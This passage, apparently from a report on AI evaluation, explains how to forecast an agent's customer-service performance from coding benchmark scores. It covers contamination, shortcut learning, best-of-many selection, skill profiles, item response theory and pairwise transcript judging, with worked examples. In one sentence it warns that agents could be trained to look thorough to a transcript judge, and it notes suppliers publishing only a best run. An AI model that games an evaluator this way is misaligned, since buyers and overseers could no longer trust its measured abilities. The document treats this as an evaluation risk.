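Training on similar tasks is harder to detect, and it isn't cheating. A developer might write thousands of programming exercises in the style of the benchmark. The agent would then do well on new exercises of the same kind, so testing it on them would reveal nothing unusual. Its score would be a fair measure of that kind of coding, but a customer service forecast based on it would still be too high.

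### Giving every model the same preparation

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, measured how much unequal preparation distorts comparisons between models. They ranked 61 open models on 24 benchmarks covering language understanding, common sense, question answering, science, maths and medicine. They then fine-tuned (further trained) every model on each benchmark's own training questions and ranked the models again. The test questions were separate, so the fine-tuning did not reveal the answers.

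They measured agreement between benchmarks with Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders.

| | Models as released | After the same preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Average agreement between two benchmarks | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Agreement between the two maths benchmarks | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| Average agreement of NQ-Open with the other benchmarks | 0.23 | 0.74 |
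| Average agreement of benchmarks with skill at predicting new text | 0.48 | 0.74 |
| Share of variance in the first principal component | 70% | 86% |

Two benchmarks typically disagreed about the order of 24% of model pairs before the extra training (a Kendall's τ of 0.52) and 12% after it (0.76). Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Kendall's τ is usually lower than the rank correlation used so far. If scores are normally distributed, these values correspond to rank correlations of about 0.71 and 0.92, so before the extra training the benchmarks agreed about as well as those in Epoch AI's data.

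Some of the improvement may come from learning the expected answer format rather than the subject. NQ-Open, which had the largest gain of any benchmark named in the table, requires a written answer, whereas most of the others are multiple choice. A model that knows the answer can still lose marks on NQ-Open by writing a paragraph when the scoring program expects a name.

Results on new text count against the possibility that fine-tuning made the models more alike instead of revealing how good they already were. Zhang and colleagues collected web pages and papers from 2025, after all the models' release, and measured how well each model predicted the next word. For models without instruction training, the ranking on this task before any fine-tuning had an average agreement of 0.78 with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning. The differences between these models therefore existed already,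 but the same check failed for models with instruction training.

The rankings after fine-tuning measure potential, or how good a model becomes once it is trained for the task. That matters to an airline that plans to fine-tune an open model on thousands of its own past conversations. But a model with high potential can still handle refunds badly without that training, so if the airline will use the agent as delivered, it needs to know how the agent performs now, and the relevant agreement is 0.52.

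The models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, so a buyer who compares a few leading models should expect less agreement than 0.76, even after fine-tuning all of them.

The airline probably can't fine-tune every rival agent, but it can ask for results on several coding tests that differ in format. If an agent scores 97% on one test and is only average on the rest, the supplier probably prepared it for that test. The airline should then base its forecast on the agent's mean score across all the tests.

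### Training that concentrates on one subject

Training a model in one subject can also change what it does in others. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, examined more than 20 open models trained to reason. Most that did well in maths had not improved similarly in other domains. Training method predicted which models had improved elsewhere better than size or design did.

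The two main methods were supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate worked solutions, often written by a stronger model. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own solutions, and training makes the kind that end in a correct answer more likely.

Since the 20 models differed in many other ways, Huan and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They trained copies of one model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on the same maths questions. One copy learned to imitate step-by-step solutions from the larger Qwen3-32B, while another learned by reinforcement, with only the correct answers as a guide.

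| Average score on | Original model | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four maths tests | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Four other reasoning tests | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Programming (one of these four) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Four tests that need little reasoning | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |
| Following instructions (one of these four) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |

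(The paper prints 60.0 as the average on other reasoning after reinforcement learning, but its four scores average 51.0.)

Supervised fine-tuning raised the maths average by 22 points but lowered the instruction-following score by 27. The two scores usually rise together, so someone who saw only the maths result would have predicted better instruction following. Reinforcement learning raised maths by 26 points and left instruction following almost unchanged, so a forecast from the maths score would have been too high there too.

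The drop after supervised fine-tuning may reflect a change in how the model answers more than a loss of knowledge. On HaluEval, a test of whether the model can recognise invented information, its score fell from 35.7 to 2.3. The usual version of this test asks for a yes or a no, so random answers would get about half right. A score near zero suggests that the model was no longer answering in the expected form. It had also picked up habits from maths: when Huan and colleagues asked for a short resignation email, the model's output included words such as "wait" and "alternatively", which belong in a long calculation. A developer might fix this easily, but an airline that used the model as delivered would still have a poor agent.

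Later studies complicate the contrast between the two methods. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) reproduced the limited transfer with the same short training but got a different result with longer training. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) tested models at many points during supervised fine-tuning. Their reasoning outside the training domain improved at first, often peaking early, and then got worse. Reinforcement learning mainly restored what they had lost. Comparing only the finished models can therefore make supervised fine-tuning look worse than it is and reinforcement learning look better than it is.

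*How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) also found that reinforcement learning on maths did less damage in other domains, but the gains there were limited. The evidence supports reinforcement learning as the safer method, but not as a reliable way to improve performance in untrained domains.

Training transfer can also work in only one direction. *When Domains Interact* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, using maths, science, logic or puzzles. Training on any of the four raised the model's score on MATH-500, a set of maths problems, by about 20 points, but its logic and puzzle scores improved mainly when it trained on logic or puzzles. A correlation between two tests is the same in both directions, so it can't reveal this asymmetry. Even if training on customer service made agents better at coding, training on coding might not improve their customer service.

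Part of such a gain in maths may again come from the form of the answers. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), a model scored 13% on MATH-500, largely because it didn't put its answers in the form the scoring program required. It scored 55% after supervised fine-tuning on finding counterexamples to mathematical statements, and 65% after reinforcement learning. The paper attributes part of the rise to the form of the answers, and the real transfer to reinforcement learning.

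An agent can become specialised even if its model never changes. Some agents store written "skills", which are instructions distilled from earlier tasks, and look them up when they seem relevant. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coalition-Aware Skill Reliability for Self-Evolving Agents*, removed one stored skill at a time to measure its contribution. A skill for adding information to memory raised the agent's score by 0.084 on LoCoMo, the test on which the agent had collected its skills, but lowered it by 0.035 on HotpotQA. The 95% interval for the HotpotQA figure includes zero, so the skill may not have done any harm there, but there was no sign of the benefit it brought in the source domain.

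The airline should therefore ask how the original model scored before the supplier's specialised training and without any stored skills. If coding improved by 20 points and nothing else did, the original model's coding score is a better basis for the forecast. If instruction following got worse, even a forecast based on that score may be too high.

### Shortcuts

Research on image classifiers supplied some of the best evidence that a source score can predict performance on unfamiliar data. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) compared many models' accuracy on familiar data, which resembled their training images, with their accuracy on shifted data, which differed in some systematic way. The data included images of everyday objects, satellite images and wildlife photographs. When the two accuracies are plotted against each other, the models lie close to a line, so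 a model that is more accurate on familiar data is usually more accurate on shifted data too. This held across model designs, training times and amounts of training data. The relationship was weaker for some artificially altered images and for a set of tissue images.

The collapsed-lung example shows how a shortcut can break this relationship. Suppose half of the images show a collapsed lung, and 5% of the healthy-lung images contain a chest tube. One model classifies images only by whether they contain a tube, while another uses the appearance of the lung itself and is 85% accurate at every hospital. The table gives their accuracy at hospitals that differ in how many patients already had a tube when the image was taken (the numbers are invented).

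| Collapsed lungs with a tube | Tube detector | Lung reader |
|---|---|---|
| 90% (the source hospital) | 92.5% | 85% |
| 80% | 87.5% | 85% |
| 50% | 72.5% | 85% |
| 0% (before any treatment) | 47.5% | 85% |

The tube detector is better at the source hospital and at any other hospital where more than 75% of collapsed lungs have a tube, and worse where fewer do. Before treatment, when doctors most need a diagnosis, it misses every collapsed lung.

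This agrees with a theoretical result in *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (Salaudeen et al.), which shows that familiar and shifted accuracy have no strong positive correlation when a shortcut's link to the right answer reverses, or becomes weak enough, in the shifted data. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) argues that many popular test sets show a strong correlation only because they contain no such change. According to Stanford HAI, the researchers also found harmful shortcuts in a collection of 2 million comments from news sites, so the problem isn't limited to images. A close relationship between the two scores among the reference systems may therefore mean only that the same shortcuts worked in both tests.

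A model with higher average accuracy can still do worse on some groups of cases. At the hospital where 80% of collapsed lungs have a tube, the tube detector has the higher accuracy overall, yet it misses every patient with a collapsed lung and no tube. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, found similar groups in widely used test sets. In some cases, more than half of the shifted examples belonged to a group for which higher accuracy on familiar data predicted lower accuracy. The search used thousands of models and looked for examples that the best ones got wrong, excluding those that were simply hard to classify (MIT EECS, *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*). A search this broad could find some of these groups by chance, but the examples in a group also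 shared recognisable content, which is less likely to happen by chance.

Wrong labels in the training data can reverse the relationship between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on shifted data. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) trained models on coloured digits whose colour was a misleading cue. With few wrong labels, the two accuracies rose together, but with many, one rose as the other fell. In a similar experiment on satellite images, the positive relationship returned when the researchers stopped training before the models had memorised the wrong labels.

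More recent models use shortcuts too. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) fine-tuned two models that handle both images and text on examples with misleading cues. The models then did better on new kinds of misleading cue but worse on ordinary images, which suggests that some of their original accuracy on ordinary images came from shortcuts. Statistical corrections may not solve the problem. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compared methods that estimate a model's accuracy on shifted data without the right answers, and found that they failed where shortcuts were strong.

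In coding, a bug report that names the faulty file could raise the score as the chest tube did. An agent that relies on such hints will do well on a benchmark that has many of them, but passengers rarely name the fare rule that applies to their ticket. The airline can ask for separate scores on problems with and without hints. If the two scores differ greatly, the one without hints is the better basis for a forecast.

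### The best of twenty scores

A score may also be high partly because of how the airline or the supplier chose it. Suppose twenty agents each solve 80% of coding problems in the long run, and each takes a test of 500 problems. Each score has a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2/500), or 1.8 points, due to chance. The highest of twenty normally distributed scores is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-scoring agent will get about 83.3%. That agent is no better than the other nineteen, and its score overstates its ability by about 3.3 points.

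Suppose the agents do differ, with true success rates that have a standard deviation of 2 points around 80%. Their test scores then have a standard deviation of √(2² + 1.8²), or 2.7 points, and the best score will be about 85.0%. The reliability of the test among these agents is 4/7.2, or 0.56, so on average only 56% of the winner's lead over the mean reflects a higher true success rate. Its expected true success rate is 82.8%, which is 2.2 points below its score.

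The forecast formula already allows for some of the luck in a top score through regression to the mean. If the twenty candidates' true success rates varied as much as those of the reference agents, choosing the top scorer would add no further error. But the candidates' true rates differ much less than those of the reference agents, whose scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, so luck contributes far more to the winner's lead than the formula assumes. If a supplier runs the same agent twenty times and publishes only the best result, that adds another error, which the formula doesn't allow for at all if the reference scores came from single runs.

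Selection is most misleading when a score depends on a few cases. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) tried many settings for correcting shortcuts in image classifiers and kept the versions that did best on a validation set, which is data held back for making such choices. Those versions did significantly worse on the final test. One rare group had only two examples in the validation set, so a version could get both right by luck. A version that is right half the time on that group has a one in four chance of getting both right. Among twenty such versions, there is a 99.7% chance that at least one will.

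The remedy is to choose an agent using one set of problems and estimate its ability using another. The airline should ask how many versions and runs the supplier tried, then test the chosen agent once on a new set of coding problems. Selection does not bias this second score.

### Systems unlike the reference systems

Even if an agent's score is legitimate, the agent may be too different from the reference systems for their results to predict its performance well. In *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) studied this with an easier problem than the airline's. They tried to predict a model's score on a whole benchmark from its answers to at most 50 of the questions and other models' full results. They compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, each with results from at least 84 models.

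The predictions worked well when the new models came from the same pool as the known ones. A simple regression on 50 random questions reduced the average error by 37% compared with taking the model's average on those questions. It also did better than most methods that select the questions carefully.

The researchers then used the weaker models to predict the scores of the best ones. Most methods now did no better than the simple average, which ignores the other models. The exception was a method that uses the errors on the tested questions to correct its predictions for the rest, but its advantage was modest and shrank as the new models moved further ahead of the known ones. Across the experiments, predictions were worse for models whose answers were less like those of the known models.

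This error could make the airline's forecast too low or too high. If the reference systems are all weak at the target, the forecast can be far too low, as a forecast from the spring models would have been for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. But an agent built in an unusual way could do much worse than its coding score suggests. The airline also has no results from the target, whereas Zhang and colleagues always had a few answers from the benchmark they were predicting.

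In the earlier example, the supplier's 97% was 2 standard deviations above the reference average. Only about one of 40 reference agents would be likely to score that high, so the forecast depends mostly on extending a line fitted to weaker agents. The airline should check how many reference systems scored near 97%, and whether they fail on the same coding problems as its agent. If few scored that high, or if their failures have little in common with its agent's, the range around the forecast should be wider than the formula gives.

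### Ratings on an inflated scale

Sometimes a score looks high because of the scale. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) studied public registries where customers can rate AI agents. The registries run on several blockchains, which are shared databases that no single organisation controls. Among 159 agents with ratings on both BNB Smart Chain and Base, nearly all averaged between 90 and 100 on BNB Smart Chain, while the same agents ranged from 40 to 100 on Base. A rating of 95 on BNB Smart Chain might look exceptional, although it was ordinary there.

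Standardising the ratings would remove a constant difference between the registries, but it can't help here because the rank correlation between the two sets of ratings was only 0.05. With 159 agents, the 95% interval runs from about −0.11 to 0.20, which rules out a relationship as strong as those between most benchmarks. An agent's rating on BNB Smart Chain is therefore almost useless for predicting even its rank on Base.

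The ratings on Base are not a good measure of quality either. Xiong and colleagues found signs of coordinated fake accounts among 59% of reviewers on BNB Smart Chain and 91% on Base. Reviewers also rated different things, such as personality on one registry and the risk of a contract on the other. Some used a scale from 0 to 5, others used 0 to 100, and some entered 1 for yes, which counts as one point out of 100 in a plain average of an agent's ratings.

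This problem also occurs, in a milder form, when almost every current agent scores above 95% on a benchmark. Before using a score, the airline should find out how other agents did on the same scale, who did the scoring and what they were scoring.

### A checklist for the source score

| Question | Effect on the forecast if the answer is yes | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Could the agent have seen the test questions? | Too high | Use newer or rewritten problems |
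| Did the supplier prepare it for this kind of test more than other developers did? | Too high (too low if it prepared less) | Compare several coding tests with different formats |
| Did its training concentrate on coding? | Too high, especially after supervised fine-tuning | Compare the original model's scores in and outside coding |
| Do the test problems contain hints that the target lacks? | Too high, and the order of agents may reverse | Score problems with and without the hints separately |
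| Is this the best of many scores? | Too high | Run the chosen agent once on fresh problems |
| Is the agent stronger than the reference systems, or unlike them? | Wrong in either direction | Look for reference systems with similar scores and similar failures |
| Does nearly every agent score high on this scale? | Too high if taken at face value | Compare with other agents' scores on the same scale |

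## Drawing more from the source domain than its score

An agent that scores 97% on 500 coding problems has failed 15 of them. One such agent might fail mostly on very long problems, while another fails when a bug report is vague and it has to work out what the user meant. The second agent would probably do worse at customer service, even though both have the same score. An evaluator who knows which problems an agent solved, or who has the transcripts (full records of its reasoning, messages and use of tools), may be able to predict its performance better than one who has only the score.

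### Matching demands to abilities

A benchmark average is a poor guide to performance on individual tasks, even those in the same benchmark. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, which scored 79.8% on AIME, a maths competition. Using that average as a forecast gives the same prediction for an easy AIME problem as for a very hard one. The paper's method, ADeLe, measures tasks and AI systems on the same scales, so an evaluator can compare what a task requires with what a system can do.

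Of the 18 scales, eleven cover cognitive abilities, such as logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning and understanding what other people think, and five cover branches of knowledge. Another measures how unusual a task is, since a system may simply remember a familiar one. The last measures volume, or how much material a task combines, which matters because errors accumulate. An agent that gets each of ten simple sums right 95% of the time gets all ten right only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), although ten sums need no more skill at arithmetic than one.

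Each scale has a written rubric that describes its levels, from 0 (no demand) to 5 and above, with three example tasks per level. A language model applies the rubrics, and Zhou and colleagues checked its ratings against people's. They used the model to rate 16,108 questions from existing benchmarks.

To profile a system, an evaluator runs it on these questions and plots its success rate against the demand level on each scale. If its success rate for logical reasoning starts near 100% at level 1 and falls to 50% at level 4, its ability on that scale is about 4. The 18 abilities form its profile.

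Suppose a passenger has used the outbound half of a return booking for three people and wants a refund on the rest. She thinks all three tickets are flexible, but only two are. The agent has to work out the refund, notice her mistake and explain it. The ratings here are invented, and the other 14 are low enough to ignore.

| Scale | Demand of the task | Ability of the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Quantitative reasoning | 2 | 4.5 |
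| Logical reasoning | 3 | 4.2 |
| Understanding other people's thinking | 4 | 2.8 |
| Volume | 2 | 3.9 |

The agent will probably fail, because the task requires more understanding of the passenger's thinking than the agent has. The profile also helps identify a remedy, which is to show the conditions beside each ticket on the booking page. The passenger would then be less likely to hold the false belief, and the demand might fall to 2, which would change the forecast to success.

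This comparison is crude, because a system that falls just short on one scale may still succeed. For better forecasts, Zhou and colleagues trained an assessor, a small statistical model that uses a system's past results to estimate how likely the system is to succeed at each combination of demands. The assessor also accounts for how easy the answer is to guess, which matters for multiple-choice questions. It needs only the text of the task, so it can forecast before the system answers. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) uses the same ratings to estimate the risk of a wrong answer in advance.

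Zhou and colleagues tested the method on 15 language models and 63 tasks. They compared it with two kinds of assessor that work directly from a question's text, one using embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) and the other a fine-tuned language model. The assessor based on demands predicted success better than both, and its advantage was largest on tasks and benchmarks left out of its training. The airline also needs a prediction for an unfamiliar task, but the other two methods usually do badly on those, so clearly beating them doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast.

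The scales may also help with level claims. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study’s model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026), an account of the version published in *Nature*, says people disagree about whether AI can reason partly because their tests demand very different levels of reasoning. The same agent can therefore pass one "reasoning" test and fail another, and the demand ratings can show which test is closer to the airline's work.

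Zhou and colleagues criticise factor analysis, the family of methods behind the general factor, because its factors are hard to interpret and depend strongly on which models and benchmarks are in the sample. For example, the strength of Krakauer's first component changed with the models' release dates. Standardised scores also depend on the sample. The supplier's agent is 2 standard deviations above average today, but without changing it could be average among next year's agents. Its ADeLe profile would stay the same, because the levels come from written rubrics and the agent's own results. However, a mistake in the rubrics, or by the language model that applies them, would affect every forecast.

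The airline couldn't get a full profile from the coding results alone. Few coding problems involve a person with a false belief, so there would be almost no data points for that curve. Zhou and colleagues found that many benchmarks don't even cover a full range of levels of the ability they are supposed to measure. The supplier would have to run its agent on a broader set of questions.

The study has two further limits for customer service. It used ordinary benchmark questions and left interactive work for later, so it doesn't show how well the ratings predict performance in a long conversation that involves changes to a database. The scales also measure what a system can do, not how it tends to behave. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding scales for traits that affect safety, but the current 18 don't address a claim about severe failures.

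### Estimating abilities from individual answers

Item response theory, which test designers have long used for school and university exams, estimates a person's ability and the difficulty of each question from the same table of right and wrong answers. In a common version, the probability that a system with ability θ answers question i correctly is

$$P_i(\theta)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_i(\theta-b_i)}}$$

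Here b is the question's difficulty, on the same scale as ability, and a is its discrimination, or how sharply it separates stronger systems from weaker ones. When ability equals difficulty, the probability is 50%.

Suppose an agent has an ability of 1.5 and a question has a difficulty of 0.5 and a discrimination of 1.2. The exponent is −1.2 × (1.5 − 0.5) = −1.2, so the agent's probability of answering correctly is 1/(1 + 0.30), or 77%. For a question with the same discrimination and a difficulty of 2.5, it is 23%. If that harder question had four options, guessing would raise the probability to 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.23, or 42%.

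Fitting the model means finding the abilities and difficulties that make the observed answers most likely. If all questions have the same discrimination and no one guesses, the ability estimate depends only on how many answers were correct, not on which ones. If discriminations differ, a correct answer counts in proportion to the question's discrimination. An agent that solves ten highly discriminating problems then gets a higher estimate than one that solves ten problems where success depends mostly on chance.

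A single ability estimate is of limited use for a new domain. The airline doesn't know how difficult its requests are, because no one has tested other agents on them. If it assumes they are all equally difficult, the formula gives every request the same chance of success.

One solution is to estimate many abilities and record which of them each question needs. Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2026) did this for mathematics in *Beyond Scores*, using a list of 35 abilities, such as working with polynomials or finding errors in an argument. A language model labelled each question with the abilities it required, and experts checked a sample of the labels. The researchers then collected answers from 41 models and fitted a version of item response theory in which the only abilities that affect a model's chance of answering a question correctly are those in the question's label. For a new question, they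 set difficulty and discrimination to fixed values, so the forecast depended only on the model's estimated strength in the labelled abilities.

They measured the forecasts with AUC ("area under the curve"), the same measure as Rabanser and colleagues' discrimination score. Here, each pair consists of one question the model got right and one it got wrong, and AUC is the share of pairs in which the question it got right had the higher forecast. Suppose the forecasts are 90% and 60% for two questions that a model got right, and 70% and 30% for two it got wrong. Three of the four pairs are in the correct order, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5.

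Zhang and colleagues estimated models' abilities on one benchmark and used them to predict answers on another, with an AUC between 0.77 and 0.86 depending on the model and the pair of benchmarks. Averages over all 41 models, calculated here from the published results, ranged from about 0.79 to 0.84 across the six pairs. The average was lowest when multiple-choice questions in MMLU were used to predict written answers in MATH500. The ability estimates were only moderately stable, with a median rank correlation of 0.66 between benchmarks.

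However, all six pairs came from three sets of maths questions, those in MMLU, MMLU-Pro and MATH500. MMLU-Pro reuses questions from MMLU, which may have made prediction between those two easier. The method also gave an AUC of 0.77 in chemistry, 0.79 in physics and 0.78 in computer science, but each subject had its own list of abilities and its own results. No one used a model's maths profile to predict its answers in chemistry, which would have been closer to the airline's problem.

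The baselines were weak too. Zhang and colleagues compared their method with a model's overall accuracy and with ordinary item response theory. Both baselines had an AUC of exactly 0.50, which was inevitable because, with difficulty held fixed, each gives the same forecast for every question put to a given model. A simple estimate of difficulty, such as the question's length or a language model's rating, would have been a more demanding baseline.

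Even a high AUC would leave a level claim open, since it depends only on the order of the forecasts.

The benchmarks also covered some abilities poorly. Estimates were unreliable for abilities with fewer than ten questions, and only 19 of the 35 abilities had more than ten on all three benchmarks. The list included designing a procedure and carrying it out, but no question on any of the benchmarks had either label, even though following a procedure is much of what an airline wants its agent to do.

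Kearns addressed a different weakness, the tendency of the main factor to stand for model size, which standard factor models leave out. Scaling laws, which predict performance from size, include it but ignore measurement error, and Kearns argues that they fit the quirks of the benchmarks at hand. His structured capabilities model combines the two. With a single capability, a simplified version is

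$$\text{capability}=\alpha+\beta\log(\text{size})+u,\qquad \text{score}_j=\lambda_j\times\text{capability}+\text{error}_j$$

Here u is how far a model's capability lies above or below what is usual for its size, and λ is how strongly a test depends on the capability. Size affects scores only through capability, and every score contains some error.

Information beyond the score, such as a model's size, can improve a forecast. Suppose a small model and a large one both score 85 on a test. Small models average 60 and large ones 80, and among models of the same size, 80% of the variation in scores reflects real differences in ability. The best estimate of ability, on the test's scale, is 60 + 0.8 × 25 = 80 for the small model and 80 + 0.8 × 5 = 84 for the large one. The small model's score is more likely to include luck or special preparation, so its forecast for other work should be a little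 lower.

Kearns fitted the model to Open LLM Leaderboard results on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult language and reasoning problems. It predicted results on tasks left out of the fit more accurately than a method based on scaling laws. It also described the correlations between tests more simply than the standard factor model and removed the factor that mostly reflected the language models' size. But the tasks it predicted came from the same collection, and the language models' sizes were public. The airline would often not know the size of the model behind a commercial agent.

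### Reading how the agent solved the problems

The best coding agents now solve nearly all of SWE-bench Verified, so their scores show little about which is better. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), by researchers at LASR Labs, the UK AI Security Institute and several other organisations, tested whether transcripts of correct solutions contain information that the scores no longer provide.

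The researchers grouped models by the half-year of their release. To predict the abilities of eight new models, they used seven or eight models from the previous half-year as references. They counted a task as easy if the three strongest references all solved it, and gave the forecasting methods only transcripts of easy tasks that a model had solved. They then used item response theory to measure each new model's ability on the remaining, harder tasks, and compared the result with the forecast. They did this separately for science, maths, coding and cybersecurity.

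The most successful method is pairwise judging. A language model reads two correct solutions to the same task and picks the one it judges to have come from the more capable model. It sees every pair in both orders, because judges can favour whichever solution comes first. Comparisons between reference models, whose abilities are known, show how often the judge prefers the stronger model. The researchers could then convert the new model's wins into an estimate of its ability.

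For example, suppose the judge prefers the new model to a reference in 30 comparisons out of 40. The researchers add 1 to both the wins and the losses to avoid infinite values, so the log odds are ln(31/11), or 1.04. If a one-point difference in ability usually corresponds to log odds of 2, the new model is about 0.52 points above that reference. If the reference has an ability of 1.00, the estimate for the new model is 1.52. To get the final forecast, the researchers take a weighted average of such estimates over references and benchmarks, then move it slightly towards the references' average ability.

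Across 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, pairwise judging had an average squared error of 0.26, compared with 1.37 for the baseline. The typical error, which is the square root of that average, was about 0.5 points of ability instead of 1.2. Three other methods had average squared errors between 0.86 and 1.01: counting features such as length and expressions of doubt, using embeddings, and asking a judge to rate one transcript at a time from 1 to 10. None of the three was clearly better than the baseline once the researchers accounted for how certain each method's forecasts were.

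The fivefold reduction is less impressive than it looks, because the baseline assigned every new model the average ability of the reference models, with no allowance for half a year of progress. On the study's overall ability scale, the coding models of late 2025 averaged about 0.3 and those of early 2026 about 1.3. Assuming continued progress would therefore have removed much of the baseline's error, but the study didn't test a baseline that did this. The improvement was statistically significant only in coding and cybersecurity.

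The judge can also reward the wrong things. In the study's worked example, it preferred one model's answer to a physics question for its full derivation but missed an error in that derivation. If suppliers knew that buyers were judging transcripts, they could train their agents to look thorough.

### Coding transcripts reached further than maths transcripts

The researchers also used transcripts from one domain to predict ability in another. The table gives the average squared error, so lower is better.

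| Ability predicted | From the same domain | From coding or cybersecurity | From maths | From science | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.14 | 0.35 | 2.52 | 1.59 | 2.14 |
| Cybersecurity | 0.26 | 0.33 | 1.16 | 0.94 | 1.39 |
| Maths | 0.42 | 0.08 to 0.31 | | | 1.32 |
| Science | 0.21 | 0.08 to 0.31 | | | 0.65 |

(In the first two rows, the third column is for transcripts from the other of the two domains.)

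Coding and cybersecurity transcripts predicted ability in maths and science about as well as transcripts from those subjects did. Maths and science transcripts did not clearly improve on the baseline when predicting ability in coding or cybersecurity.

A likely reason is that a coding agent makes many decisions as it works, such as which file to open, what to try after an error, and when to stop. A maths solution may show only one line of reasoning. But the coding and cybersecurity tasks differed from the others in subject as well as form, and the researchers say they would need to compare both forms within one subject to separate the two explanations.

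The result is encouraging for the airline, since the source domain is coding and customer service also involves many decisions. The airline would still need reference agents with known customer service results, because the study used the references' measured abilities in the target domain to convert the judge's preferences into a forecast. The study also didn't test customer service or anything like it.

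The supplier may refuse to share the agent's reasoning. Removing the reasoning raised the error in coding from 0.18 to 0.62, still well below the baseline. With reasoning hidden for all models, pairwise judging also beat the baseline in coding for each of six commercial models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8. Judging all the tasks for one group of eight models cost between $55 and $105. Judging a tenth of the tasks cost about $6 and was enough to beat the baseline in coding and cybersecurity.

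### When new systems work differently

Pairwise judging failed badly in early 2025, when the first models trained to reason at length entered the data. The judges and references dated from late 2024, before any model in the data worked that way. The average squared error in maths was 0.24 for three new models of the older kind and 6.20 for the five reasoning models. Every forecast for the reasoning models was between 2.1 and 3.0 points too low.

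Under item response theory, a forecast that puts a reasoning model's ability 2.5 points too low can be far off. If the model has a 50% chance of solving a problem with a discrimination of 1, the forecast would put that chance at 1/(1 + e^2.5), or about 8%.

The error was still 3.37 when the reasoning text was hidden from the judges, so unfamiliar-looking transcripts were not the whole problem. Among the old models, a certain style of solution corresponded to a certain level of ability, but that relationship no longer held. More tasks or more judging would only have given a more precise estimate of the wrong relationship.

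Higher ability alone doesn't seem to have caused the errors. In the main tests, the error of pairwise judging grew with the time between references and targets, but not with how far new models were above the strongest reference. Forecasts for science models of early 2026 had an error of 0.25 with references from late 2025, but 10.39 with references from 2023. The error also grew with distance in time when the researchers predicted older models from newer ones. A forecast can therefore fail because a system is different from the references, even if it isn't better.

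Any forecast that relies on older systems can fail in the same way, including the airline's straight-line forecast. An assessor trained on old results also depends on the same demands still causing the same failures. The error range is estimated from the old systems too, so it can be narrow when the forecast is most wrong. The pairwise method is safer than a single old formula in one respect, because an evaluator can add recent models as references. The study found that losing the strongest references did much more harm than losing the weakest.

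The harm from an underestimate depends on how the forecast is used. An airline that underestimates an agent misses out on a good product. A safety team that underestimates a model when deciding whether it needs stronger safeguards could release a dangerous model without them.

### Choosing among the methods

| | Matching demands to abilities | Estimating many abilities from answers | Judging pairs of transcripts |
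|---|---|---|---|
| Needed from the agent | Results on a broad set of rated questions | Individual results in the source domain | Correct transcripts, preferably with reasoning |
| Needed from other systems | Nothing for the profile | Individual results from many systems (41 in the maths study) | Transcripts from several recent systems and their results in the target |
| Needed from the target | Tasks to rate | Tasks to label with the same abilities | Reference systems' results |
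| Targets reached so far | New tasks and benchmarks of ordinary questions | Other maths benchmarks | Harder tasks in the same domain; maths and science from coding |
| Known failures and gaps | No estimate for demands missing from the test; long interactive tasks untested | Poor estimates for abilities with few questions; no transfer between subjects tested | Ability of early reasoning models badly underestimated; maths transcripts poor for coding |

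The airline could start by rating a sample of its own requests on the ADeLe scales, which it could do without the agent or any rivals. If most requests needed little beyond logical reasoning and simple arithmetic, the coding record would be fairly relevant. If many depended on a passenger's mistaken beliefs, the airline would know to ask the supplier how well the agent handles such beliefs, since a coding score contains little evidence of that ability. Pairwise judging would be more useful for choosing among several agents with nearly equal coding scores, if the airline could find recent agents with results on a test such as τ-bench to use as references.

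## Deciding whether the target must be measured

Based on its coding score, the supplier's agent has a 19% chance of resolving at least 85% of passengers' requests. The airline can act on that forecast or pay for a trial in customer service first. A trial is worth paying for if a plausible result would change the airline's decision and the expected loss avoided is more than the trial costs.

Write a for an action, such as deploying the agent or declining it, t for a possible test result, and U for the payoff. The value of the test is

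$$V=\sum_t P(t)\,\max_a E[U(a)\mid t]\;-\;\max_a E[U(a)]$$

The first term is the expected payoff if the airline sees the result before choosing, and the second is the expected payoff of the best choice it could make now. The airline should run the test if V is greater than the cost. If the same action is best after every possible result, the two terms are equal and V is zero.

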